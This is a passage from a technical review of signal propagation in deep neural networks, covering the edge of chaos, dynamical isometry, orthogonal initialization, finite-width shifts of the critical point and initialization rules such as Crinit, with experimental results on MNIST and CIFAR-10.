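The outputs are closest to uniformly distributed at q = π²/12 ≈ 0.82. At smaller q they bunch around zero and the network is close to linear, and at larger q they pile up at the extremes. The settings with q* = 0.82 form a "line of uniformity", σb² = 0.82 − 0.36σw², which crosses the edge of chaos at σw² = 2.00 and σb² = 0.104.

Bukva and colleagues then trained 100-layer tanh networks from many points along the edge. On MNIST, points between the nearly linear end and the line of uniformity did equally well. At commonly used learning rates (step sizes), accuracy fell sharply beyond σw² ≈ 2.5. Lower learning rates moved the drop to larger weights, sometimes by up to a factor of ten. On CIFAR-10 the decline was gradual. The line of uniformity therefore only roughly predicts where accuracy starts to fall. Schoenholz and colleagues had tested a stretch where saturation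 was not yet a problem, so their experiment could not have revealed its effect. Bukva and colleagues conclude that starting on the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. Saturation may not be the only cause of the decline, because κ also increases along the edge and similarity between inputs fades faster.

In *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, Caesar (2026) measured that loss directly. He sent 128 pairs of inputs with a wide range of similarities through random tanh networks and calculated how much information the final similarities carried about the original ones. The information stayed constant along the edge until κL reached about 2, and then fell. Hayou and colleagues' rule is equivalent to κL ≈ 1, a somewhat lower limit. Caesar's limit gives a steady signal of 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96, well below the line of uniformity at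 0.82.

He then trained narrow networks, with 64 neurons per layer, for two epochs on MNIST, using 100 networks for each initialization. The table gives their average test accuracy with tanh.

| Initialization | Position | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | ordered phase | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| LeCun's rule (σw² = 1) | end of the edge of chaos, no biases | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| He's rule (σw² = 2), designed for ReLU | chaotic phase | 93.9% | 56.7% |
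| Chosen point on the edge | edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |

The PyTorch networks learned nothing. Their 11.4% accuracy is what a network gets by calling every digit a 1. For the other networks, the starting point had little effect on accuracy at 32 layers but mattered a great deal at 96. Even at 32 layers, networks started at the chosen point trained faster, reaching 85% training accuracy in 164 steps, compared with 234 for He's rule and 257 for LeCun's.

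LeCun's rule is on the edge of chaos, at the point that Combette and colleagues identified as the only practical one for carrying similarity to unlimited depth. Their analysis assumes infinite width, but in layers of 64 neurons the typical signal at that point shrinks with depth. He's rule also puts ReLU networks at their critical point, yet the 96-layer ReLU networks averaged 49.1% accuracy. Caesar's chosen point also came with a first layer scaled so that the signal started at its steady size, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the position alone. A further correction for width raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, within the margin of error.

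### Memorizing images and classifying new ones

These experiments mostly define success as learning within a fixed number of steps. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) separates a network's ability to fit its training data from its ability to handle new data. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table whose entry for each pair of images measures roughly how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for the other. In an infinitely wide network the table stays fixed during training, so it determines what the network learns and how fast.

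- **Ordered phase.** All entries approach the same value as depth increases. A step on any image then changes the outputs for all images equally, so the network quickly learns the average answer but takes exponentially longer with depth to learn what distinguishes the images. The small remaining differences between entries still depend on the images, so a network that does manage to train can classify new ones.
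- **Chaotic phase.** An image's entry with itself grows exponentially with depth, while its entries with other images stay bounded. The network can memorize each training image separately, but this tells it almost nothing about any other image.
- **Edge of chaos.** An image's entry with itself becomes three times its entry with any other image, however similar the two are. The network can train at any depth, and its ability to classify new images declines only as 1/L. This slow decline helps explain why convolutional networks with thousands of layers could still classify new images.

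The factor of three assumes a nonzero steady signal. Combette and colleagues show that, at the point without biases, the table instead becomes proportional to the correlations between the network's outputs, so it still reflects which inputs were similar.

Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Far into the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% accuracy on its training images and about 10% on new ones. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but the networks that did train generalized better.

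This seems to contradict Schoenholz and colleagues, whose deep chaotic networks failed to learn even the training data. The difference probably comes from the learning rate. In the chaotic phase, the largest workable rate shrinks in proportion to 1/χ1ᴸ, so it is tiny in a deep network. Xiao and colleagues calculated a suitable rate for each network, whereas Schoenholz and colleagues used the same rate for all weight variances at a given depth. A small enough rate can therefore let a deep chaotic network memorize its training data, but it does not make the network perform well on new data.

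Dropout in every layer limits the trainable depth, but in this analysis a single dropout layer just before the output can keep an ordered network from becoming exponentially slow to train. These results hold for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Xiao and colleagues say their theory does not directly apply to networks that are too narrow or trained with large learning rates.

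### Plain networks compared with plain networks

Most of these tests compare one plain network with another. They show that a good starting point can make a deep plain network trainable, but not that such a network is worth building. In Caesar's short training runs, networks were less accurate at 96 layers than at 32 under every rule that let them train. He points out that deep ReLU networks in practice rely on skip connections and normalization, which change how signals propagate.

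Hayou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activity across a batch of examples, to their 200-layer networks on the edge of chaos. It lowered accuracy for all three activation functions and reduced the tanh networks to random guessing. But these networks had no skip connections, so the result is weak evidence about the networks that people normally build.

The theory also describes networks only before training. Fernandez Sarmiento measured the correlation between different CIFAR-10 images in the last layer of a 12-layer ReLU network with 0.1% dropout. It was 0.90 before training, in line with the theory, and 0.76 after 35 epochs. Training lowered the correlation, whereas adding more random layers would have raised it toward 0.98.

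## Must a network preserve signals in every direction?

At the edge of chaos (χ1 = 1), a layer preserves the squared size of a small difference between two signals only on average over all directions, so it can still stretch differences in some directions and shrink them in others. For example, a layer of two neurons might multiply the squared size of a difference by 1.9 in one direction and by 0.1 in the other. The average is 1, so the layer counts as critical. But if ten such layers act on the same two directions, the squared size grows by a factor of about 613 (1.9¹⁰) in one direction and shrinks by a factor of ten billion in the other.

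Random layers rarely line up this neatly, because the directions one layer stretches are unrelated to those the next one stretches. After ten random layers the average squared size is still 1, but most of that average comes from a few differences that happened to be stretched repeatedly. The squared size of a typical difference falls to about 4% of its original value. Error signals pass backward through the same matrices, so a correction may reach the early layers at full strength along a few directions and hardly at all along the others.

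### Learning time in linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, introduced a stricter condition, dynamical isometry. It holds when all singular values of the Jacobian from input to output are close to 1, so that small differences keep their size in every direction. They began with linear networks, whose neurons have no activation function. A deep linear network can compute only what a single layer could, but because its layers' weights are multiplied together, it goes through the same plateaus and sudden improvements in training as nonlinear networks.

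Suppose that each of L layers multiplies some feature of the data by a strength a. The whole network then multiplies the feature by u = aᴸ. If the correct value is s, gradient descent changes u at a rate proportional to

L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

The largest stable step size shrinks like 1/L, which cancels the L in front, so in a deep network u changes at a rate of about u²(s − u). If u starts near 1, learning takes a similar number of steps at any depth. If u starts at 0.001, learning begins about a million times more slowly, and the delay is inversely proportional to the starting value of u. So a deep network learns quickly only if its starting weights pass on every useful feature at a reasonable strength.

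Gaussian weights can preserve a typical signal's size on average without preserving signals in every direction. When Saxe and colleagues multiplied many random Gaussian matrices together, most singular values of the product were close to zero and a few were very large. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so all its singular values are 1, and any product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on handwritten digits, tuning the learning rate for each depth. The number of training steps kept growing with depth when the networks started from ordinary scaled random weights, but it leveled off when they started from orthogonal weights. The gap was modest at around six layers, a common depth at the time.

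They also calculated the singular values of a random 100-layer tanh network with orthogonal weights and no biases. At the edge of chaos, a sizable share of the singular values stayed in a moderate range. With smaller weights, they became extremely small. With weights 10% larger, they spread out, but less than those of a linear network with Gaussian weights.

### What spreads the stretch factors

A nonlinear layer multiplies a small difference by its weights and by the slopes of its activation function, and either can make the stretching uneven. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution of singular values for very wide random networks. Its main features follow from the variance of the squared singular values. At the edge of chaos their mean is 1, and because the layers' directions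 are unrelated, the variances of the layers add up:

variance = L (w + E[φ'⁴] / E[φ'²]² − 1)

Here w is 1 for Gaussian weights and 0 for orthogonal ones, and the averages run over the neurons of a layer. The remaining terms measure how much the squared slope differs from neuron to neuron.

A deep network with Gaussian weights cannot achieve dynamical isometry, because the variance of the squared singular values is at least the depth L for any activation function. In a 100-layer linear network with Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value is about 273.

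With ReLU, orthogonal weights are not enough. Half of the neurons have slope 0 and half have slope 1, and this variation adds 1 to the variance at each layer, the same amount that Gaussian weights add. A critical ReLU layer with orthogonal weights doubles the squared size of a difference in half of the directions and erases it in the other half, much like the two-neuron example. Rescaling the signal does not change this, because half of the inputs are negative at any scale.

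Tanh is close to a straight line near zero, so its slope is nearly the same at every neuron when the signal is small. When the steady signal q* is small, the slopes add only about 8q*² to the variance per layer. A designer can make this as small as desired by moving along the edge of chaos toward σw² = 1 and σb² = 0. The table lists the formula's results for the three kinds of 200-layer network that Pennington and colleagues trained.

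| Network at the edge of chaos | Variance with orthogonal weights | Variance with Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σw² = 1.05 (q* ≈ 0.026) | 0.9 | 201 |
| tanh, σw² = 2 (q* ≈ 0.82) | 98 | 298 |
| ReLU, σw² = 2 | 200 | 400 |

They trained these networks, with 400 neurons per layer, on CIFAR-10 with four different optimizers and tuned the learning rate for each. Orthogonal weights helped the first network in the table a great deal and the other two very little, which may explain why earlier attempts to use them in nonlinear networks gave mixed results. The tanh network with σw² = 1.05 and orthogonal weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. In that network, the choice of weights also mattered much more than the optimizer.

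Pennington and colleagues then measured how training time depends on the depth L of orthogonal tanh networks with q* = 0.025. The number of steps grew only as √L, provided the learning rate shrank as 1/L. But they counted the steps to about 25% accuracy, when guessing gives 10%, so the result describes the start of learning. They also found that networks with a small but nonzero q*, which start without perfect isometry, preserved isometry longest during training, learned fastest and were most accurate on new images.

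### A proof for deep linear networks

Singular values at initialization are, by themselves, a poor guide to the thousands of training steps that follow. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) proved in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* that, for linear networks trained by gradient descent on squared error, the advantage of starting with orthogonal weights lasts throughout training.

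With orthogonal weights, the width that guarantees fast training does not depend on depth. The proof uses the fact that a network with L layers can reach the right answer with only a small change to each weight matrix, proportional to 1/L. Changes that small keep the singular values of any run of consecutive layers shorter than the whole network within 10% of their starting values. Gradients therefore neither vanish nor explode in any direction during training, and with the best learning rate the excess error falls by a fixed fraction at each step, about as fast as in a single-layer network.

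With Gaussian weights, the width has to grow almost in proportion to the depth, because a typical signal shrinks from layer to layer even though its squared length is preserved on average. A Gaussian layer of width d multiplies the expected length by at most 1 − 0.1/d, so after L layers the expected length is at most about e^(−0.1L/d) of what it was. If d grows clearly more slowly than L, this factor becomes exponentially small, and so do the gradients. Hu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, the error then stays on a plateau for a number of steps that grows exponentially with a power of the depth, even at very large learning rates.

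Hu and colleagues trained linear networks of 10 to 1,000 neurons per layer and up to 700 layers on artificial data. The width a network needed in order to learn grew in proportion to its depth when the weights were Gaussian, but hardly changed with depth when they were orthogonal. They suggest that the same mechanism explains the training speed of nearly linear tanh networks, but the theorem doesn't cover networks with activation functions.

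### A plain network with 10,000 layers

The best-known demonstration is *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018), on convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network slides a small window of weights across the image and holds a list of numbers, called channels, at every position. Xiao and colleagues showed that these networks have the same ordered phase, chaotic phase and edge of chaos as ordinary ones, and can again be trained only to a depth of about six depth scales.

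But a convolutional network can lose signals even at the edge of chaos. If its random weights are equally large on average across the window, each layer partly averages neighboring positions, like a blur. On a row of eight positions with a window three wide, the smoothest pattern that still varies along the row keeps about 80% of its strength per layer, which leaves about 1% after 20 layers. Only patterns that are uniform across the image survive to great depth.

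Delta-orthogonal initialization removes the blur. It sets every weight in the window to zero except those at the center, which form a random orthogonal matrix connecting the channels of one layer to those of the next. At the start of training, signals at different positions therefore don't mix as they pass through these layers, and the network has to learn how to combine them.

Xiao and colleagues trained plain tanh networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers this way. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% accuracy on new MNIST digits and 82% on new CIFAR-10 images. The number of passes through the training data did not depend on depth.

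Further experiments separated the two ingredients of the recipe:

- **Orthogonal weights made training faster.** A 4,000-layer network with Gaussian weights at the edge of chaos was still below 60% on MNIST after 90,000 steps. With orthogonal weights, a network of the same depth reached 95% after 10,000.
- **Concentrating the weights at the center of the window improved accuracy on new images.** With orthogonal weights spread evenly over the window, networks of very different depths learned their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images fell with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers. In a series of Gaussian networks, accuracy on new images fell faster with depth the more evenly the starting weights filled the window.

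Accuracy on new images stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers, so the experiment did not show that 10,000 layers are useful. A 50-layer version reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, although that network kept the images at full resolution, which was impractical for the very deep ones. Xiao and colleagues concluded that skip connections and normalization probably do more than make deep networks trainable, and that they help define a better kind of model.

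### Can isometry survive at any depth?

In August 2026, Combette and colleagues reported that a plain network at the critical point loses dynamical isometry as it gets deeper, even with orthogonal weights. This result seems to contradict Pennington and colleagues.

They analyze the point where the edge of chaos begins, which for tanh is σw = 1 and σb = 0. The signal there fades as q ≈ 1/(2ℓ). Tanh's mean squared slope is about 1 − 2q for small signals, so layer ℓ multiplies the mean squared singular value by about 1 − 1/ℓ. From the second layer on, the product is

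1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (L − 1)/L = 1/L

This decay is slow enough for the 100-layer network of Saxe and colleagues, which sat at exactly this point, to look nearly isometric.

Orthogonal weights still help because they make signals in different directions shrink together. At layer ℓ, the slopes add about 2/ℓ² to the relative variance of the squared singular values. The sum of these contributions stays bounded as depth increases, so the spread of the squared singular values stays in proportion to their mean. With Gaussian weights, the spread relative to the mean grows as √L. In a simulated 64-layer network with a sine activation function, the singular values decreased together under orthogonal weights, while under Gaussian weights the smallest ones approached the limit of the computer's precision. Orthogonal weights also remove the largest random errors caused by finite width. In 100 layers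 of 400 neurons, the relative error in the correlation between two signals is on the order of 50% with Gaussian weights and 5% with orthogonal ones.

Combette and colleagues trace the disagreement to Pennington and colleagues' assumption that the slopes have the same distribution in every layer. The assumption is false at the point without biases, because the signal keeps shrinking. But it holds for the networks that Pennington and colleagues trained, which are slightly further along the edge, where a small steady signal exists.

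The two results are compatible because Pennington and colleagues choose a smaller q* for deeper networks. They too find that orthogonal networks lose isometry at any fixed q*, since the variance is proportional to L. By the formula above, keeping the variance near 1 in a tanh network requires q* of about 0.04 for 100 layers and less than 0.004 for 10,000. A designer can therefore come close to isometry at any chosen depth, but no single q* works for all depths. The input must also start at the steady size, because the first layers shrink a larger input and shrink small differences by about the same factor.

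### What the neural tangent kernel adds

Combette and colleagues argue that the loss of isometry matters less than it seems, because it cancels out of the neural tangent kernel, which governs learning. The kernel is a table of how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another.

Suppose the table's entry is 1 for each of two images with itself and 0.9 for the pair. The network's errors on the two images can be split into a shared part and a difference. Training reduces the shared part at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the difference at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A learning rate that removes the shared part in one step removes only about 5% of the difference, so the network needs about 43 steps to cut the difference to a tenth. If the pair's entry were 0.5 and the learning rate were chosen the same way, the network would need six steps.

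Each layer contributes to an entry the product of two similarities, one between the two images' signals entering the layer's weights and one between the error signals coming back. At the critical point of tanh, the signals' size gives the first similarity a factor of 1/(2ℓ) at layer ℓ, and the fading Jacobian gives the second a factor of ℓ/L. Each layer therefore contributes 1/(2L) times the correlation between the two signals, and the L layers add up to half the correlation. For a sine activation function, the entry equals the correlation itself.

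How a very deep network learns at this point therefore depends on how similar its inputs already are when they reach the last layer. If the inputs are not too large, these similarities are close to those in the original data, so the network first learns the patterns along which the data vary most. Large inputs lose some of their similarity on the way through the network, which is a reason to rescale data before training. Elsewhere on the edge of chaos, the table eventually loses this information.

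Combette and colleagues tested the relation in random networks with orthogonal weights and 128 layers of 256 neurons, and the entries fell on the predicted lines for both sine and tanh. The theory again assumes a fixed table, which requires few outputs as well as great width. It also describes a network that passes on the similarities in its input without building new ones. Combette and colleagues note that a purely linear network would preserve similarity perfectly but could not create structure that the task needs and the input lacks. They leave open how much of the original similarity a network should give up to create that structure.

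## What changes in networks of realistic width?

At infinite width, every random network with the same settings multiplies a small squared distance between two signals by exactly χ1 at each layer. A real layer averages over only N neurons, so this factor has relative variations of order 1/√N. In a linear network with Gaussian weights and 64 neurons per layer, the factor typically differs from its expected value by about 18%. These variations don't average out over many layers, because the factors multiply.

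### Why the signal shrinks in most networks

Caesar gives a simple example. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. The average factor is 1, so the network would be critical in mean-field theory. After two layers, the four equally likely results are 1.21, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.81. They still average 1, but three of them are below 1. After 100 layers, the median distance is 0.61 of the original, and only about 31% of networks have a larger distance than they started with. After 1,000 layers, the median is below 0.007 of the original, and only about 5% of networks have a larger distance. The average stays at 1 because the distance has become very large in the few networks where 1.1 came up unusually often.

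Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each layer adds either ln 1.1 = 0.0953 or ln 0.9 = −0.1054, which average −0.005. When the factor varies only slightly, its average logarithm is lower than the logarithm of its average by about half its variance. The variance here is 0.01, so the difference is about 0.005.

In a linear network with Gaussian weights and N neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the squared distance by a random factor with variance 2/N. After L layers, the typical squared distance has therefore fallen to about e^(−L/N) of its initial value, and the variance of the squared distance's logarithm has grown to 2L/N. For ReLU under He's rule, the variance per layer is 5/N, because about half of the neurons block the difference, and the typical squared distance falls to about e^(−2.5L/N). The shrinking distance and the growing variance both depend on the ratio of depth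 to width. A 100-layer ReLU network typically keeps 78% of the squared distance with 1,000 neurons per layer, but only 2% with 64.

Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved that in ReLU networks whose layers may differ in width, the expected variance of the squared signal size across layers grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the widths. This sum is about L/N when all widths are equal. They suspected that this variation interferes with learning, because each update barely changes the weights leaving a layer with a very small signal and practically randomizes those leaving a layer with a very large one.

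They tested the prediction by counting the passes through MNIST that a network needed to reach 20% accuracy. Networks that alternated between 30 and 10 neurons per layer took about as long as networks with 15 neurons in every layer, because 1/30 + 1/10 = 1/15 + 1/15. Networks with 20 in every layer, which have the same total number of neurons as the alternating ones, trained faster at every depth. For a fixed number of neurons, equal widths are best, and width should grow roughly in proportion to depth. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the underlying matrix products when depth and width grow together and applied the results to vanishing and exploding gradients.

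### An initialization for typical signals

He's rule keeps the average squared signal constant, so the typical signal shrinks. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, calculated how quickly this happens with leaky ReLU, the variant that gives negative inputs a slope α. They proved that in a network without biases, the logarithm of the signal's size, divided by the depth, approaches a fixed Lyapunov exponent λ. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ,

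λ = ln σ + I(N, α)

where I is an integral that a computer can evaluate easily. Here λ describes the size of one signal instead of the distance between two. The table gives their values for α = 0.1, and the last column follows from the second.

| Neurons per layer | λ, He's rule | λ, scaled orthogonal weights | Typical signal size left after 100 layers, He's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.188 | −0.123 | 0.000000007 |
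| 16 | −0.085 | −0.053 | 0.0002 |
| 64 | −0.020 | −0.012 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.9 |

Lyapunov initialization chooses σ so that λ is zero. This makes the weights about 21% larger than under He's rule at width 8, and 2% larger at width 64.

Kogler and colleagues also proved that the logarithm of the signal size is roughly Gaussian in deep networks, with a standard deviation that grows like √L, so some networks still start with huge outputs and others with tiny ones. A refined version of the method draws a number of candidate networks proportional to √L and keeps the one whose average output size is closest to 1.

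In tests on MNIST with extremely narrow networks, 100 layers of 10 neurons each, every version of the method clearly beat the standard rules. Networks either failed to learn or generally scored above 85%, so the main benefit was a better chance of training at all. Choosing among candidates helped in the first five epochs but not later.

In a second test, networks with 60 layers of two neurons were trained to fit a polynomial. After 10,000 steps, the median error under He's rule was 3.18, about the same as always outputting zero. The best version of the new method reached 0.10. Ordinary scaled orthogonal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the new method with Gaussian weights and no candidates (0.63).

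The theorems apply to leaky ReLU and closely related activation functions. Convergence to a fixed exponent fails for plain ReLU, where every neuron in a layer can output zero. In the researchers' tanh simulations, the spread was not Gaussian.

### Does the edge of chaos move?

Researchers disagreed about whether finite width also moves the edge of chaos. In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) used methods from field theory to calculate corrections in powers of 1/N. They expected the critical point to shift but found it unchanged. They advised skepticism about this result because their theory breaks down at the critical point.

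Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) got a different result from simulations. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, they calculated Lyapunov exponents over 100,000 layers of random tanh networks with σb = 0.3. In narrow networks the exponent was negative at every weight variance they tried, so they found no chaotic phase. In wider networks it changed sign near the mean-field critical point, and with 50 neurons the whole curve was close to the one for infinite width.

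Tamai and colleagues then averaged results over 10,000 networks at each of several widths N, all initialized at the mean-field critical point. Two signals became alike faster than mean-field theory predicts. The data fitted an extra loss of (μ/N)ε per layer, on top of the κε² that curvature causes. The fit gave μ ≈ 0.66, but they did not calculate μ from theory. They concluded that mean-field theory works reasonably well only if N is at least μL, where L is the depth.

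D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) mapped the boundary in *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*. They sent two random inputs through networks of 1,000 layers, with 20 to 1,000 neurons each, and recorded the distance between the outputs for a fine grid of weight and bias variances. At 1,000 neurons, fully connected and convolutional networks gave the same map, with two clear phases. In narrower networks the boundary was fractal, meaning that magnifying it reveals further irregular detail. They also sent two different error signals backward and again found a fractal boundary. Slight changes in the weight scale can therefore move a given narrow network from one phase to the other and back, so a formula for the edge can describe only what networks of that width usually do.

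### The distance as a random walk

In November 2026, Caesar calculated the shift. He follows the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby signals. Each layer adds a random step to it, so the logarithm performs a random walk, and its average step, the drift, is

drift = ln χ1 + a1/N

At infinite width, only ln χ1 remains. The number a1 depends on the activation function and the steady signal. Its largest term is

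−½ (3E[φ'⁴] / E[φ'²]² − 1)

which is half the variance of the layer's factor, multiplied by N and with a minus sign, as in the example with 1.1 and 0.9. It equals −1 for a linear network and −2.5 for ReLU. The smaller terms arise because the size of the signal also varies from layer to layer and because the difference between two signals becomes partly aligned with the signals themselves.

For tanh at σb² = 0.05, the formula gives a1 = −1.68. Simulations of random networks gave −1.72 with 16 neurons per layer and −1.68 with both 64 and 256, so the formula is accurate even for quite narrow networks.

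The typical distance keeps its size when the drift is zero, which requires ln χ1 = −a1/N. Since a1 is negative, χ1 has to be slightly above 1, and the weights have to be larger than mean-field theory says. At a fixed bias variance, the edge moves by

Δσw² = −a1 / (N × s)

where s is the rate at which ln χ1 rises with σw². For tanh at σb² = 0.05, s is only about 0.21, because larger weights also push more neurons onto the flat parts of the curve. The shift is therefore about 8/N. At 64 neurons per layer the edge moves from σw² = 1.76 to 1.88, and at 1,000 neurons by less than 0.01. The simulated shift was 0.14 at 64 neurons, a little more than the formula gives, and matched it within the statistical error from 256 neurons up.

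The shift is small but accumulates over many layers. On the mean-field edge, a typical network with 64 neurons per layer shrinks the squared distance between two inputs by a factor of 14 over 100 layers, so in practice it is in the ordered phase. About 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the distance is common to all pairs of inputs in a network, and the rest varies from pair to pair.

Gradients follow the same walk because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. A random error signal traveling backward therefore has the same distribution of total stretch as a random difference traveling forward. This argument doesn't need the gradient independence assumption. In simulations with 64 neurons per layer, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8% of its value at the output on the mean-field edge and 83% on the shifted edge. The gradients of an ordinary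 classification loss on MNIST images behaved the same way.

With orthogonal weights, only the activation function makes the factors vary, and the measured shift is about four times smaller. The theory overestimates the effect in this case by 15% to 21%, and Caesar has not found out why.

### Typical and average networks move in opposite directions

The average distance over many networks behaves differently from the typical one, because the few networks in which the distance explodes dominate it. If the logarithm is approximately Gaussian and its variance grows by b1/N per layer, the average distance grows at a rate of

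ln χ1 + (a1 + b1/2)/N

For a linear network a1 + b1/2 is −1 + 1 = 0, and for ReLU it is −2.5 + 2.5 = 0, so in both cases the average is steady exactly at the mean-field point, as in the example with 1.1 and 0.9. For tanh at σb² = 0.05, b1 is 3.99 and the sum is about +0.32. The excess comes mainly from correlations between successive layers. If the signal happens to be small in one layer, it stays small for a few layers. The neurons in those layers sit on the steep part of the tanh curve, so several large factors follow one another.

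At the mean-field edge of a tanh network, the average distance therefore grows while the typical distance shrinks. A designer would have to use smaller weights to keep the average steady and larger ones to keep the typical distance steady. In the 64-neuron networks whose median squared gradient fell to 8%, the average rose to 1.6 times its starting value. The estimate of +0.32 is rough because it depends on rare extreme networks, but the measured growth rate of the average was positive at every point with 64 or more neurons.

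This explains the disagreement. Field-theory calculations work with averages over networks and expand them in powers of depth over width. In this expansion, a shift of order 1/N in the critical point looks like a small correction proportional to depth. It becomes recognizable as a shift only when the depth is comparable to the width, where the expansion fails. Simulations that follow single networks measure the typical distance. Tamai and colleagues' μ is a third quantity, which describes the average for inputs that start far apart. The typical value is the relevant one for training a single network.

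### Where to start on the line

Even when the typical distance is kept steady, we can still choose the steady signal q*. A larger q* makes the network more nonlinear but also increases κ, the rate at which differences between pairs of inputs are erased. Tamai and colleagues show that κL affects learning through the neural tangent kernel. If κL is too small, the kernel's entries are nearly equal and training is slow, and if it is too large, the network learns each training image almost in isolation. The largest acceptable κL they derive is at least a hundred times the smallest, so the range gives little guidance.

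Caesar's measurements give a narrower answer, with information about similarity falling once κL exceeds about 2. At κL = 2, a pair of unrelated inputs (ε = 1) ends up at about ε = 1/3, while a pair with ε = 0.001 hardly changes. A thousandfold range of differences therefore shrinks by a factor close to e, to roughly 330-fold. He calls this limit the compression budget and recommends the largest q* that stays within it. The limit is measured, not derived, but small training runs at several depths also did best at or slightly below it.

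In wider networks, the final similarities carry more information about the original ones. In 40-layer tanh networks within the budget, they carried about 0.8 bits per pair at 64 neurons per layer and 2.0 bits at 512. For ReLU, the figures were 0.4 and 1.2 bits.

His initialization rule, Crinit, combines the two results. It takes the activation function, depth and width, finds q* from the budget, and sets

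σw² = e^(−a1/N) / E[φ'(√q* z)²]

The bias variance then follows from the equation for the steady signal. If this variance is negative, the rule uses no biases and starts at the end of the shifted line. For tanh with 64 neurons per layer, that end is at σw² = 1.31 instead of 1, a shift of order 1/√N. The rule also scales the first layer's weights so that the signal already has size q* in the first hidden layer.

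### How much the correction helps training

The table shows Caesar's results for tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons after two epochs on MNIST, averaged over 100 networks per row. The first and third accuracies repeat those given earlier for LeCun's rule and the chosen point on the edge.

| Initialization | σw² | Test accuracy | Networks that reached 85% on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
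| LeCun's rule | 1 | 71.3% | 10 |
| LeCun's rule, adjusted to keep the typical signal steady | 1.016 | 74.4% | 18 |
| Mean-field edge of chaos, q* from the budget | 1.244 | 89.3% | 88 |
| Crinit | 1.311 | 90.3% | 91 |
| Orthogonal weights | 1 | 94.3% | 100 |
| Crinit with orthogonal weights | 1.246 | 95.5% | 100 |

Most of the gain over LeCun's rule comes from the choice of q* and the first layer, which the third row already includes. The width correction adds little, and orthogonal weights help far more. In a larger comparison of 1,000 pairs of 32-layer networks, accuracy was 95.14% without the correction and 95.15% with it. The corrected networks needed 4% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy.

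The benefit of shrinking the first layer's weights has little to do with signal propagation. Gradient descent takes steps that don't depend on the size of the weights, so a layer with smaller weights changes faster relative to its size. To separate the two effects, Caesar trained networks that shrank the input instead of the first layer's weights, which left the starting signals identical. After four epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the 96-layer network with the smaller input scored 82.5% on validation images, and the one with smaller weights scored 84.6%. He concluded that the benefit comes from the first layer's step size rather than the signal it starts with.

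Tuning the weight scale also improves the standard rules. On Fashion-MNIST, Crinit beat the tuned rules in eight of twelve comparisons and tied in four. With an ordinary first layer, it won two, tied nine and lost one. Crinit's practical advantage is that it replaces the search for a good weight scale with a calculation. For tanh networks without biases, the search gave σw² = 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted 1.31 and well above LeCun's 1, which supports the theory. The exact value seems to matter little. In a smaller test with 32 neurons per layer, accuracy rose until σw² was about 1.06 and then stayed flat up to 1.5.

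For ReLU networks of the same size, raising the weights to keep the typical signal steady made no difference (48.0% compared with 49.1% under He's rule), since the angles between signals stay the same. This is consistent with the results of Kogler and colleagues, whose networks were so narrow that the signal practically vanished under the standard rules. At 64 neurons and 96 layers, the typical signal still has about 15% of its original length, and the greater problem is that all inputs have become alike. Leaky ReLU can reduce this compression, because a larger slope makes the function straighter. Crinit chose a slope of 0.74 for 96 layers, and the networks reached 92.5%, not counting 21 of the 100 that diverged. At a lower learning rate, none diverged and the average was 91.1%.

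When a network is much deeper than it is wide, no tanh setting satisfies both conditions. With 96 layers of 32 neurons, a network at the mean-field point with the recommended q* shrinks the typical squared distance to less than 3% of its original value. Weights large enough to prevent this also enlarge the steady signal, which pushes compression to almost twice the budget. The two settings scored 68.4% and 66.0%, while leaky ReLU networks reached 89.4%, excluding the 22 that diverged.

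## How do skip connections and normalization change the picture?

Most practical deep networks tolerate starting weights far from the edge of chaos because they have skip connections and normalization. Skip connections became standard after *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), by the group that proposed He's rule. The paper reported that a plain 56-layer convolutional network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on its training images. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by passing signals unchanged through its extra layers, so the problem was in the training. Skip connections carry an unchanged copy of the signal past each group of layers, and the layers learn what to add to it.

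### How much one block stretches a difference

A residual block adds the output of a branch F, usually two or three ordinary layers, to its own input:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + a F(xₗ)

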